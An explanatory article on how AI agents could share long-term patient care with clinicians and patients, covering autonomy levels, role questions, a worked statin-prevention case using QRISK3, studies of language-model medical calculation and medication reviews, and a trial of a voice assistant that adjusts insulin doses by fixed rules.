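# AI agents in long-term patient care and the division of roles with clinicians and patients

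## Long-term care, AI agents and the roles in a treatment decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) agents for long-term care are programs that help manage or prevent a patient's chronic illness over months or years. Depending on its design, an agent may calculate a patient's risk of disease, order blood tests, check prescriptions, change the dose of a drug or refer the patient to a specialist. Today, clinicians (doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other licensed professionals) do this work together with patients, who take the medicines and live with the results. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Universities, companies and public bodies are building and testing these agents, and each project must settle which decisions the software may make, which need a clinician and which belong to the patient.

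### Care over months and years

Longitudinal care is the care of one person over months or years, and unlike a single consultation, it has no natural end. One example is the care of chronic kidney disease, which affects an estimated 10 to 13% of adults worldwide. In *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026) explain that clinicians must measure kidney function repeatedly, adjust medicines, keep blood tests on schedule and move the patient to the next kind of care in time. They argue that the main difficulty is carrying out, reliably and for years, treatment already known to work. Drugs may be started late, tests may be missed and doses may not be reviewed.

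Chronic illnesses change slowly and often unevenly. In *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use endometriosis, which causes recurring pelvic pain, to show how this complicates treatment. A patient may need weeks or months to find out whether a hormone treatment helps, and it may help only somewhat. Her goals can also change in the meantime. If she first wanted less pain but now wants to become pregnant, a plan that was working may no longer suit her.

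Several clinicians share the work, too. After a kidney transplant, surgeons, kidney specialists, pharmacists and nurses each see only part of the patient's condition. A patient who goes home after hospital treatment for heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid builds up in the body, passes from the ward to a family doctor and a cardiologist. A few missed tablets and a small rise in weight may each look minor, but together they are a warning, and someone has to see both to recognise it.

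Long-term care repeats the same steps. For example, a man with diabetes and early kidney disease might agree with his doctor on the goal of keeping him off dialysis for as long as possible. The doctor estimates his risk of losing kidney function, often with an equation that turns age and test results into a probability, and orders further tests if the estimate leaves doubt. The next step is to choose a treatment and check whether the drug interacts badly with his other medicines or is unsafe for kidneys that clear drugs slowly. Over the following weeks, the doctor uses repeat tests to adjust the dose in steps until the drug works without unacceptable harm, which clinicians call titration. If kidney function keeps falling, the doctor refers him to a specialist, and they all revisit the goal and the risk estimate in light of the new findings. Choosing tests, treatments and follow-up in this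 way is called management reasoning, to distinguish it from diagnosis.

### What makes a program an agent

Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, defines an AI agent as a program that pursues a goal over several steps. It gathers information, chooses an action, uses a tool such as a health record or a calculator, takes in the result and revises its plan. The language model at the centre usually needs ordinary software around it, called the "harness", to do this. The model writes a structured request, for instance to fetch a patient's last three potassium results. The harness carries out the request and returns the results, and the model writes its next request. The harness also stores the agent's memory, keeps a log and defines the agent's permissions, so a hospital can set it to let an agent read records but not prescribe.

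Older kinds of software do parts of this job. A risk calculator only turns a set of measurements into a probability. An alert fires when a result crosses a fixed threshold, whatever else is going on with the patient, and clinicians receive so many alerts that they tire of them. A chatbot can discuss the result fluently but has no lasting goal and no authority to act. *Artificial intelligence in nutritional oncology* illustrates the difference with a cancer patient who is losing weight. A conventional model assesses whether the patient is malnourished, whereas an agent works to keep the patient well nourished throughout treatment.

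In practice, agents include the older tools and need them. Ahn reports an experiment in which Goodell and colleagues had language-model agents do clinical calculations. When the agents could use purpose-built calculators, wrong answers fell from 88% to 16% for agents based on Meta's LLaMA models and from 64% to 4.8% for those based on OpenAI's GPT models. Newer models may well calculate better unaided, but even the best result in that experiment left about one answer in twenty wrong, which is a high error rate for drug doses. Thongprayoon and colleagues therefore want fixed rules that the model's reasoning cannot override, such as a ban on ordering drugs toxic to the kidneys when the patient's kidney filtration rate is below 30 (a healthy young adult's is about 90 or more).

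Writers on medicine use the word "agent" loosely. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, define it more strictly than most. They count a system as an agent only if it evaluates what it finds along the way and changes its next step accordingly, so connecting several models or running a language model through a set series of steps is not enough. This kind of adjustment applies to one patient's plan and does not require the model to retrain itself during live care. Thongprayoon and colleagues consider such retraining unsuitable for high-risk decisions and expect people to test each update before it reaches patients.

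### Memory without goals

An agent that supports a patient for years has to remember past conversations, and developers have often treated this as a storage problem. Lin and colleagues, whose April 2026 framework draws on about 40 earlier studies, describe the common method, in which the software summarises past conversations and gives the summaries to the model when the user returns. Such an agent can recall that a patient tried a drug in March, but it doesn't link that fact to her goal. It lacks a record of why she tried the drug, what would have counted as success, and whether anyone still has to check if it worked.

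In the framework, an agent needs four things beyond a store of old chats: coherence, continuity, adaptation and agency. Coherence means keeping the reasoning along with the facts and marking which parts are guesses. For example, the agent should record it as a hypothesis that a patient's pain gets worse before her period when she has slept badly. Continuity means bringing unresolved questions back at a sensible time and recording partial progress. A reminder app can check whether a patient took her tablet, but it typically treats a goal as done or not done, while many illnesses improve and worsen over time. Adaptation means revising the agent's assumptions as well as its advice. If a treatment stops helping, the agent should question its own picture of the illness before it assumes that the patient is skipping her tablets. Agency concerns how much initiative the agent takes. For example,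 it should take more in the first weeks after a hospital stay for heart failure and less once the patient is stable and confident.

These aims conflict, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that holds on to its interpretations can end up treating a wrong early guess about the patient as fact, but it loses continuity if it revises them too readily. It is also much harder to measure whether software kept the right information than whether it stored something. Lin and colleagues propose a framework but did not build or test an agent, and their patients are illustrative examples. Their criticism that current systems neglect goals may be too sweeping, since *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, from Google, describes a coaching agent that sets goals with users and tracks their progress. But a goal that one user sets with one program is simpler than a goal shared by several people. After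 a patient is hospitalised for heart failure, for example, a cardiologist may change the target while the family doctor and the patient are still working towards the old one.

### How much an agent does alone

Autonomy is the extent to which an agent works without human involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes it from agency, the capacity to act, which depends largely on the agent's tools. (Lin and colleagues use "agency" for something closer to autonomy.) A program that runs unsupervised all day but can only call a calculator has a lot of autonomy and little agency. One that can reach many systems but asks its user before each action has more agency and less autonomy. Developers choose the level of autonomy, and they don't have to raise it when they use a more capable model.

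In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) observe of public offices that how hard an action is to undo depends on the action, regardless of who authorised it. The same is true in medicine, where a clinician can delete a draft prescription but nobody can take back a swallowed tablet. Safin and Balta also argue that an agent with more autonomy should have less power to change things, because people catch fewer of its errors when they are less involved. So a clinic could reasonably let an agent search its records overnight for overdue tests and still require a signature on every prescription.

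A heart failure patient takes a diuretic, a drug that makes the body pass more water, but the patient's weight is rising, a sign of fluid buildup. At the lowest step, the agent gives advice. It tells a nurse that the dose looks too low, and the nurse does the rest. At the next step, the agent acts after approval. It prepares a new prescription, which takes effect only after a clinician reviews and accepts it. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) describes medical agents of this kind, which draft orders, messages and referrals and then wait for sign-off.

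At a further step, the agent acts within a protocol, a set of written rules that clinicians approve in advance to link each finding to an action. The protocol might allow one extra tablet a day after a weight gain of two kilograms, up to a stated maximum, and the agent applies it without asking each time. At the highest step, the agent decides on the change itself and makes it without review, and clinicians see it afterwards, if at all. Thongprayoon and colleagues propose matching the step to the risk. In their scheme, an agent may monitor laboratory results and draft documents automatically, needs a clinician's confirmation to change a medicine, and only supports the clinician in decisions such as stopping a transplant patient's immune-suppressing drugs.

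Approval is required for every proposal the agent makes, whatever its quality. Escalation, in which the agent hands a case to a human clinician, happens only when the record is contradictory, the agent's confidence is low, or the case falls outside the agent's permitted scope. This saves clinicians' time in ordinary cases, but much of the protection then depends on the agent detecting its own limits, and an agent that is confident but wrong will not escalate. A fixed approval step avoids that weakness but requires many more reviews, and whether those reviews catch errors has to be tested.

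The word "autonomous" on a product doesn't reliably show what role the clinician has in a treatment decision. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use to bill for their services, and its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, defines three levels of autonomous software. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician must accept or reject it. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), which uses a different three-level scale, would place a similar arrangement at the middle level at most, because a clinician reviews the output before anything happens to the patient. At the AMA's Level II, the clinician has a reasonable opportunity to stop an impending action, for example through an alert. At Level III, the software starts treatment itself and continues unless a clinician intervenes. At both of these levels, a clinician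 who doesn't respond because they are busy or away from the screen has in effect approved the action.

So far, AI agents in healthcare mostly have little autonomy in practice. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study, found that "agentic" systems in healthcare mainly provide assistance within tight limits and leave judgment to people, with one participant saying, "We don't like autonomy here."

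### Six questions about roles

A level of autonomy says how much the agent does alone. It leaves out who does the rest, and in long-term care the rest may fall to a patient, a nurse, two doctors and a pharmacist. Six questions fill the gap, here with the heart failure patient as the example:

- **Who sets the goal?** The patient tells her cardiologist that she wants above all to stay out of hospital, and they agree on that.
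- **Who proposes?** The agent detects the rise in her weight and suggests a higher dose of the diuretic.
- **Who approves?** A heart failure nurse with authority to prescribe reads the proposal and signs it.
- **Who acts?** The agent sends the prescription to the pharmacy, and the patient takes the tablets.
- **Who watches the result?** The agent collects her daily weight, and a pharmacist checks her potassium a week later, because diuretics can lower it.
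- **Who answers for harm?** If her potassium falls and her heartbeat becomes irregular, the nurse, the hospital or the company that made the agent has to account for the dose.

The answers can change from one stage of the loop to the next. The same agent might be free to order a repeat blood test but have no authority over the dose. The answers also change with the agent's level of autonomy. Under a protocol, nobody approves the individual dose, because the clinicians gave their approval when they signed the rules, perhaps a year earlier and with other patients in mind.

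The last question concerns accountability, the duty to explain a decision and bear its professional and legal consequences. The rules are least developed here. According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, existing governance frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should grow with an agent's autonomy, or how to divide accountability when an AI-supported action contributes to a patient's injury. Lin and colleagues use "accountability" to mean tracking a patient's progress and setbacks. They leave liability to each country's law, and ask that an agent make clear when, why and under whose authority it acts.

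## A worked case of preventing heart attack and stroke

In this invented case, a 58-year-old man tells his doctor that he wants to avoid a heart attack. He gave up smoking some years ago, takes no regular medicines and has never had heart disease or a stroke. His systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) is 142 mmHg. His total cholesterol is 5.7 mmol/L, including 1.1 of HDL cholesterol, which is associated with lower risk, and about 3.6 of LDL cholesterol, the kind that statins lower.

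An agent could take part in every step of his care, which involves calculations, rules and judgements. A calculation turns data into a number, and anyone who repeats it correctly gets the same answer. A rule, such as one in a protocol, sets in advance what to do about a given finding. A judgement involves weighing things that neither arithmetic nor a rule can settle, such as how much he minds taking a tablet every day. Most of the rules here come from NICE's *Cardiovascular disease* (2023), a guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises Britain's National Health Service (NHS) on treatment.

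### From measurements to a ten-year risk

Doctors can calculate his risk with QRISK3, the equation NICE tells them to use for people aged 25 to 84 who do not yet have cardiovascular disease. It estimates the chance that a person will develop coronary heart disease, or have a stroke from a blocked artery or a transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage that clears), within ten years. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, derived it from the records of 7.9 million patients in English general practices and checked it on another 2.7 million. The inputs include age, sex, ethnicity, smoking, blood pressure, body mass index, the ratio of total to HDL cholesterol and the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood. They also include illnesses such as diabetes, kidney disease and migraine, and drugs such as steroid tablets.

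The equation is a Cox model, a type common in medicine, and has this form:

ten-year risk = 1 − S^R, where R = e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

S is the share of reference people who stay free of cardiovascular disease for ten years. A reference person has average measurements and none of the listed illnesses. Each x is one of the patient's inputs, either a difference from the average or a 1 for an illness he has. Each b is a weight the researchers estimated from the records, separately for men and women. R is the ratio of the patient's rate of disease to the reference person's. For illustration, if 97% of reference men stay free of the disease and this man has five times their rate, his risk is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%. This example uses 14% as his result.

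Because the weights add up inside the exponent, their effects multiply. Among men, light smoking multiplies the rate by 1.74 compared with not smoking, a one-unit rise in cholesterol ratio by 1.19, and a 20-point rise in systolic blood pressure by 1.14. The full equation also uses curves for age and body mass index, and several of its multipliers change with age.

A risk of 14% means that about 14 in 100 men with his score would develop the disease within ten years, but nobody can tell from the score whether he will be one of them. NICE's committee agreed that no such tool is very good at separating people who will have an event from those who won't, but still found the scores useful for deciding on treatment. Among men in the validation group, the mean predicted risk was 6.4%, but 7.5% developed the disease.

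Doctors in the United States can use the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations. According to *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, the basic version needs age, sex, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, kidney filtration rate, diabetes, smoking, and treatment with blood pressure drugs or statins. This version estimates ten-year risk for ages 30 to 79 and thirty-year risk for ages 30 to 59. In *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations*, Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) found that PREVENT worked well in 361,778 primary care patients and that its version for disease of the arteries did better than the older US equations. PREVENT's overall score also counts heart failure, which QRISK3 leaves out, so 14% on one is not equivalent to 14% on the other, and an agent would be wrong to apply a British threshold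 to the American score.

### Missing and wrong data

A computer can do the sum easily, but the inputs come from health records, which have gaps. Only about a quarter of the men whose data were used to build QRISK3 had body mass index, cholesterol ratio, blood pressure and smoking status all recorded, and only 38% had a cholesterol ratio at all. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues filled the gaps with statistical estimates from each patient's other data. That works for fitting an equation to millions of people, but the estimate for one man can be far from his true value.

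Small errors add up. Suppose somebody typed the man's blood pressure as 124 instead of 142. Using the published multipliers, his risk comes out at about 12.5%. If his cholesterol ratio of 5.2 is missing and the software substitutes 4.4, the average for men in the study, he gets 12.3%. If the record lists him as someone who never smoked, he gets 11.7%. Each error alone leaves him above 10%, the level at which NICE says to offer a statin. All three together give 9.2%, and he drops off the list of people to treat. (These figures are rough, because some multipliers are different at his age.)

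A blank field can also raise or lower the score without anyone noticing. NICE warns that QRISK3 can overestimate risk when fields are empty. A missing ethnicity can make the score too low for some patients, because the equation treats "not recorded" as white. Pakistani men have 1.61 times the rate of white men whose other inputs are the same, so if this man were Pakistani and his ethnicity were not recorded, his score would be 14% when his true risk was about 22%.

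Drugs and minor illnesses also affect the estimated risk. One of the researchers' example patients is a man of 48 who smokes lightly, has migraines and takes steroids. The previous version of the equation, QRISK2, ignores the migraines and steroids and puts his risk at 6.4%, whereas QRISK3 gives 11%. An agent therefore has to use QRISK3 and find the steroid prescription. It also has to use the right software. NICE's *Update information* records that in October 2025 NICE removed its reference to the online version of QRISK3 because professionals should not use it for direct patient care. An agent with a web browser could open the online version, so its permissions should limit it to the calculator inside the clinic's record system.

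Some gaps call for a rule, such as ordering a cholesterol test if there is no result. Conflicting entries need judgement. If one note lists the patient as an ex-smoker and a later one lists him as a smoker, the agent can ask him.

### How well language models calculate

Goodell and colleagues showed that giving language models calculators sharply reduced their errors. The more recent *From Scores to Steps* (2025) helps locate the remaining errors by dividing medical calculation into choosing the formula, extracting the patient's data and doing the arithmetic. Researchers usually test all three steps with MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates one of 55 common medical scores.

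*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) argues that the test mostly rewards remembering formulas. Two mid-range models from the Chinese company Zhipu answered 52% and 36% of the questions correctly without the formula, and 81.5% and 85.5% when given it. Doctors don't memorise these formulas, so the higher figures are closer to what matters in practice. Even with the formula, the models got about one answer in six wrong. Most of those errors came from imprecise arithmetic or from taking the wrong value from the notes, such as one from the wrong hospital admission.

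His paper also says that a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, might score 95 to 97% at best. The figure is an estimate because he ran the stronger model only on the 198 questions that one of the weaker models had failed and assumed it would answer all the others correctly.

The test itself has errors. According to *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), the test's creators used GPT-3.5 to match patients to calculators and GPT-4 to extract the data behind the "correct" answers. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 mistakes in the calculators. Because of one, a misspelt variable name, no patient with liver disease received the points for that condition. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) cites further audits that found many of the original answers wrong, ambiguous or impossible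 to compute. A clinic could make a similar mistake in its own software, and an agent would then repeat it for every patient.

*MedMCP-Calc* (2026) comes closer to an agent's work. In its 118 tasks, the request is vague and the model has to search a database of health records for what it needs. The paper tested 23 models, and even Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, calculated correctly in only 34% of cases. Models made up medical facts, miscalculated and sometimes avoided using the tools they had. Newer models may do better, and the two tests are too different to compare directly. Still, the low score fits the pattern that finding the right inputs is harder than running the formula. For the man of 58, the agent should collect the inputs, tested software should run QRISK3, and the agent should then show the doctor each value with its date.

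### What a statin would gain him

The benefit can also be calculated. Doctors commonly use an average from the pooled statin trials, about 22% fewer major cardiovascular events for each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cholesterol. Each such reduction leaves 78% of the risk. If atorvastatin, the statin NICE recommends, lowers his LDL cholesterol by 1.5 mmol/L, it leaves 0.78^1.5, or about 69%, of his risk, which falls from 14% to about 9.6%.

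The drug lowers his ten-year risk by about 4.4 percentage points. Dividing 100 by 4.4 gives about 23, so doctors would have to treat about 23 men like him for ten years to prevent an event in one of them. In a group of 100 such men, about 86 would stay well without the drug, about 10 would have an event despite taking it, and about 4 would avoid one because they took it.

This estimate is uncertain because the 22% is an average across trial participants and his LDL may fall by more or less than 1.5. It also assumes that he keeps taking the tablets, but NICE notes that 30 to 50% of people stop within six years.

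He asked about heart attacks, which made up only 21.5% of first events in the QRISK3 data. Angina, chest pain from narrowed arteries, accounted for 41.8%, strokes for 23% and transient ischaemic attacks for 13.6%. If his own risk has the same mix, his ten-year chance of having a heart attack as his first event is about 3%, and roughly 100 men would have to take the drug for ten years to prevent one such heart attack. This undercounts the benefit, since some people with angina have a heart attack later, and a man who fears a heart attack would probably like to avoid a stroke too. But an agent that tells him "a statin cuts your risk from 14% to 9.6%" should also tell him which events that risk includes.

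### The threshold and the daily pill

NICE says to offer atorvastatin 20 mg to people with a ten-year risk of 10% or more, which includes a patient at 14%. An agent can easily apply that rule, but the 10% threshold is a judgement that NICE's committee made for everyone.

A risk of 10% does not mark any change in the body. For a man at 9%, the same arithmetic gives about 36 people treated to prevent one event, compared with 23 at 14%. The committee had evidence that statins are worth their cost to the NHS even below 10%, and it agreed that wider use would mean fewer heart attacks and strokes. It kept the threshold because only about half of those at 10% or more had a prescription for a cholesterol-lowering drug, and it thought that reaching more of them would do more good than lowering the threshold. It also told doctors not to rule out a statin below 10% if a well-informed patient wants one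 or if the score may be too low. An agent that treated 10% as a strict cut-off would ignore that advice.

The patient decides whether the tablet is worth taking. Over ten years, he would take about 3,650 tablets and have blood tests and reviews. He also has to consider side effects. About 16% of people on high-intensity statins (the group that includes atorvastatin 20 mg) report muscle pain, but according to NICE the drug causes only about 1 in 12 of those cases, so roughly 1 person in 75 has muscle pain from the statin. Severe muscle damage is extremely rare.

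Two men could reasonably choose differently given these numbers. One may have watched his father recover from a stroke and want any reduction he can get. The other may not want to feel like a patient for the sake of a 4-point difference. NICE asks doctors to discuss lifestyle changes first and offer to reassess the patient's risk after he has tried them. It also asks for an informed discussion before treatment. If the patient declines the statin, doctors should record his choice and reassess him later. An agent can prepare this conversation and answer questions about the figures, but it has no basis for deciding how much a daily tablet should bother him.

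### Tests and checks before the first tablet

Suppose he wants the statin. Before he starts, NICE asks for a set of baseline tests and measurements, including a full cholesterol profile, kidney function, liver enzymes, diabetes status, blood pressure and weight. Ordering whichever of these are missing is a rule, and probably the safest job in the whole sequence to give to an agent. Several findings then change what happens next:

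| Finding | What NICE asks for | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney filtration rate below 60 | Skip the risk calculator, treat the patient as high-risk and offer atorvastatin 20 mg | Rule |
| Kidney filtration rate below 30 | Agree any higher dose with a kidney specialist | Rule, then judgement |
| Liver enzymes raised, but less than three times the upper limit | Do not routinely withhold a statin for this reason | Rule |
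| Lasting, unexplained muscle pain | Measure creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle. If it is over five times the upper limit, repeat after seven days and do not start if it is still that high | Rule |
| Possible pregnancy | Do not give a statin. Women should stop three months before trying to conceive and not restart until they have finished breastfeeding | Rule, after asking the patient |
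| Frailty, short life expectancy or many other medicines | Weigh these in the discussion about treatment | Judgement |

NICE's simple rule against using QRISK3 for patients with kidney disease rests on a disputed judgement. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues added moderate kidney disease to the tool so that these patients could also get a score and make a better-informed choice about statins. NICE's committee advised against using it for them because nobody had validated it for kidney disease in a separate population. An agent could run the equation for such a patient without getting an error message, so somebody has to build NICE's exclusion into the agent.

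The pregnancy rule doesn't apply to a 58-year-old man, but the same agent needs it when following the same protocol for a 38-year-old woman with diabetes. Her record may not show that she hopes to become pregnant, and she may not think to mention it to a program that asks about cholesterol.

The agent must also check for interactions between the statin and other substances. Clinics have long had software that compares each new prescription with the patient's medicine list and raises an alert when the pair appears in a table of known interactions. This software gives the same answer every time, and a pharmacist can look up the entry behind an alert. But it checks only what is in the record. NICE mentions that grapefruit juice and some supplements can interfere with statins, and neither usually appears on a medicine list. An agent that talks with the patient can ask him about both.

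### Language models reviewing real medicine lists

A language model can also review a patient's whole medication list at once and look for drugs that no longer suit them. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on real patients' records rather than on exam questions about drugs, such as RxQA, which was used to test the research agent AMIE. The researchers gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the coded records of 277 adults from north-west England, many of them chosen because their treatment was complicated or risky. An experienced clinician graded each answer.

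The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 of the 277 patients, and the model had flagged all 206. It also wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 patients without a problem. But when the clinician reviewed the details of its output, the model was fully correct for only 130 patients (47%), meaning that it either identified all the problems and proposed a suitable remedy or correctly flagged none.

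The researchers attributed only 25 of the 178 failures to factual errors, such as wrongly identifying a brand of heart medicine as containing a blood thinner. In 51, the model acted on uncertain information when it should have found out more. In another 49, it applied a guideline without considering the patient. One such patient was a frail woman of 80 who had stopped several heart drugs, including her statin, nine months earlier. The model proposed restarting all of them, although standard advice can serve older people with several conditions badly.

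A further 30 failures were errors about how British care works. A woman had prescriptions for two strengths of the blood pressure drug ramipril, 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg, and the model recommended stopping one as a duplicate. She needed both to make up her 3.75 mg dose, since no single tablet contains that amount. In the last 23, the model's advice had the right aim but put the steps in an unsafe order. For example, it advised a patient to stop her contraceptive pill first and discuss alternatives afterwards.

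The researchers judged that 48% of these mistakes would cause no harm if someone carried them out unchecked, 44% would cause mild harm, and about 8% would cause moderate harm. One mistake, the sudden withdrawal of a drug that controlled a patient's heart rate, could have caused severe harm.

The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it appears because the clinician graded each case with the model's answer on the screen. A problem that both overlooked would not count as missed, and the researchers think seeing the answer inflated the agreement. The model was also inconsistent. When they ran it ten times on the same records, patients it had first cleared stayed clear in only 63% of the repeats. It had no access to a drug reference or free-text notes, and a newer or better-equipped system might do better.

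The review is simple for the 58-year-old man, who takes no other drugs. The model did best on patients like him, scoring an average of 0.83 out of 1 for people on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. It is therefore least reliable for the people who most need a review. On this evidence, a clinic could reasonably use the model alongside the fixed interaction checks to pick out records for a pharmacist to read, but should not let it stop or start drugs.

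### Follow-up and referral

NICE asks for another cholesterol profile and liver test two to three months after starting the medicine, and a review of the medicine every year. The target is a fall of more than 40% in non-HDL cholesterol, which is total cholesterol minus HDL. His was 4.6, so it should drop below about 2.8. An agent can book the test, calculate his non-HDL cholesterol and remind him if he misses the appointment.

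Suppose the result is 3.3, a fall of 28%, which misses the target. NICE's first instruction is to talk with him about whether and when he takes the tablets, though the obvious next step for a program is to raise the dose. If he has skipped half of them, a higher dose wouldn't address the cause, and he might stop taking them altogether. Choosing between a higher dose and a conversation takes judgement, and it depends on what he is willing to admit to a person or a program.

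Interruptions to treatment need follow-up too. If he takes clarithromycin for a chest infection, a doctor may pause his statin for a week because the antibiotic can raise the level of atorvastatin in the blood. NICE asks clinicians to remind patients to restart it. People easily forget this, and an agent that remembers why the statin was paused could notice if he hasn't restarted it.

Some results mean that he should see a specialist, and NICE sets fixed limits for several of them. He needs specialist assessment if his total cholesterol is above 9.0 mmol/L or his non-HDL cholesterol is above 7.5, even if no close relative had early heart disease. He needs an urgent referral if his triglycerides (another blood fat) are above 20, unless alcohol or poorly controlled diabetes explains them. If they are between 10 and 20, the doctor repeats the test with him fasting, looks for other causes and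 asks for specialist advice if the level stays above 10. An agent could follow all of these rules and draft the letter to the specialist.

Familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited condition that causes very high cholesterol from birth, is harder to judge. NICE tells doctors to assess its likelihood from the examination, cholesterol profile and family history rather than strict cut-offs alone. This man's cholesterol is far below the referral limits, so an agent that only compares numbers with limits would reassure him. But if he mentions in passing that his brother had a heart attack at 44 and his mother had "terrible cholesterol", a doctor would look again and might also ask about his children. His QRISK3 score would no longer be enough to decide his care, since NICE advises against using a risk tool for anyone with the condition.

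### Overdue care across a whole practice

The case so far began with a man who came to the doctor, but many people at the same risk never do. Since 2025, NICE's quality standard *Cardiovascular risk assessment and lipid modification* has included a statement that general practices should search systematically for adults at high risk. The guideline's method is to estimate everyone's risk from data already in the records and invite those at 10% or more for a full assessment.

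Ordinary software can do this search, because it is a calculation followed by a rule. Following up the results is harder. In the QRISK3 validation group, 17% of people scored 10% or more. At that rate, a practice with 10,000 similar adults would need to hold about 1,700 conversations, each with a patient who may have gaps in their record, another illness or doubts about statins. An agent might help by reading letters that the search cannot use, contacting patients and booking their tests.

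There is little evidence yet on how well agents do this. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) mentions that agents at Ochsner Health, an American hospital group, continuously review primary care doctors' patient lists and contact people about screening, blood tests and care after a hospital stay. The paper takes this from an industry newsletter and doesn't report how many overdue patients the agents found or missed, or whether anyone's health improved. It also cites MedAgentBench, a 2025 test in a simulated health record, in which the best models completed 70% of clinical tasks. The models had more trouble changing the record than looking something up, which suggests letting an agent compile the list of overdue patients before letting it order anything for them.

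Errors also matter more when a review covers a whole patient list. The model in Normand and colleagues' much riskier sample wrongly flagged 17% of patients without a problem. At that rate, a practice reviewing 5,000 patients without a problem would get about 850 false alarms. Staff would have to check them all or start ignoring them.

Even a correct search cannot always distinguish missed care from refused care. National audit data cited by NICE show that about half the people with a risk of 10% or more have no prescription for a cholesterol-lowering drug, but NICE does not know how many were never offered one and how many declined or stopped. If the 58-year-old man declines the statin and his doctor doesn't record it, an agent will flag him every year as a patient the practice has overlooked.

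## Insulin doses adjusted at home by a voice assistant

The man in the previous example could take the same dose of atorvastatin for years, but insulin has no standard dose. In type 2 diabetes, the body responds poorly to insulin, the hormone that lets cells take sugar from the blood, and often makes less of it over time. Up to 15% of patients need insulin treatment (Marrison, Bragg and Tran, *Type 2 Diabetes*, 2026). Most start with basal insulin, a long-acting injection that controls blood sugar overnight and between meals.

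A doctor can't calculate in advance how much insulin a patient will need. Too little leaves blood sugar high, which over years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, which can make the patient shaky and confused and, in severe cases, unconscious. Doctors therefore start with a low dose, often 10 units a day, and raise it in steps.

Marrison and colleagues note that the dose can change as often as every two or three days. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) explain in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* that in practice it usually changes at clinic visits three to six months apart, and busy doctors often leave it unchanged even then. Raising a patient's dose from 10 units to 40 in two-unit steps takes fifteen increases. That is about six weeks at one increase every three days,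 but almost four years at one per visit with visits every three months. Her doctor could make larger increases, but they are riskier when nobody checks her blood sugar the next morning.

Patients can also adjust the dose themselves. *Comparable efficacy with similarly low risk of hypoglycaemia* reports an Italian trial in which patients who adjusted their own dose with a nurse's help had similar results to patients whose doctors managed it. But patients need teaching and supervision to do this, and many clinics lack the staff to provide them. Nayak and colleagues at Stanford University tried using software for part of that work.

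### The Stanford trial

The researchers recruited 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start basal insulin or change their dose. The trial ran from March 2021 to December 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released. The patients' HbA1c, a blood test that reflects sugar levels over about three months, averaged 9.6%, while many patients aim for about 7%. For eight weeks, half of the patients, chosen at random, used a voice assistant on an Amazon smart speaker, and the other half received usual care and a speaker that only reminded them to fill in a log.

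Each day, patients in the first group said, "Alexa, check in with clinical trial." The assistant asked about recent insulin use and fasting blood sugar, which patients measure in the morning before eating. It then told the patients to keep the same dose or change it by a specific number of units. The conversation took about two minutes.

The AI handled only the conversation. Fixed rules set the dose, so the same readings always led to the same instruction. The rules followed a method published by two American associations of hormone specialists. Before the first conversation, the patient's own clinician used a web page to approve a starting dose, a target range and the rules for changing the dose. The protocol also had a maximum dose and emergency rules for very low and very high blood sugar. Clinicians could see the readings as they came in and step in if necessary. They changed the protocol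 for 4 of the 16 patients, once each. Three of these changes altered limits such as the target or the maximum, and one raised the dose.

| Over eight weeks | Voice assistant | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients who reached their target | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Insulin taken as instructed, from patients' logs | 83% | 50% |
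| Average change in fasting blood sugar | Down 46 mg/dL | Up 23 mg/dL |
| Episodes of mild hypoglycaemia | 11 | 10 |
| Average visits to a diabetes clinician | 1.3 | 1.3 |

A patient reached the "optimal dose" on the day the average of three fasting glucose readings met the target. The usual-care group has no exact median time to the optimal dose because fewer than half of its patients reached it in eight weeks. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia, and the assistant lowered the dose in response to all 11 mild episodes in its group.

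The differences are large, but the trial was tiny. The gap in patients reaching their target was 56 percentage points, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 91. Usual care was also a weak comparison, because patients' blood sugar got worse under it and their doses hardly changed. A nurse who phoned twice a week might have matched the assistant. The insulin figures are even less certain, since a patient who took every injection but didn't keep up the log would appear to have skipped them.

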